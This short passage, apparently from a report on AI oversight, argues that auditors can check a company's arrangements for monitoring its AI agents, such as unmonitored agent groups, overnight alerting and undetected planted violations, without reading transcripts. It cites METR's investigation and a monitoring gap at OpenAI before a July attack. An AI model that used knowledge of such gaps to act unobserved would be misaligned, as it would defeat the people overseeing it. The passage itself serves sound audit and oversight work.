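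Auditors could keep up with a company's arrangements for checking its agents, because those change far more slowly than the agents act. METR's investigation showed that auditors cannot keep up by reading everything the agents do. They could ask which groups of agents have no monitor, who receives an alert overnight, and how often planted violations go undetected. An evaluator with lists of OpenAI's current tests and monitors could have found the monitoring gap before the July attack without reading any transcripts.
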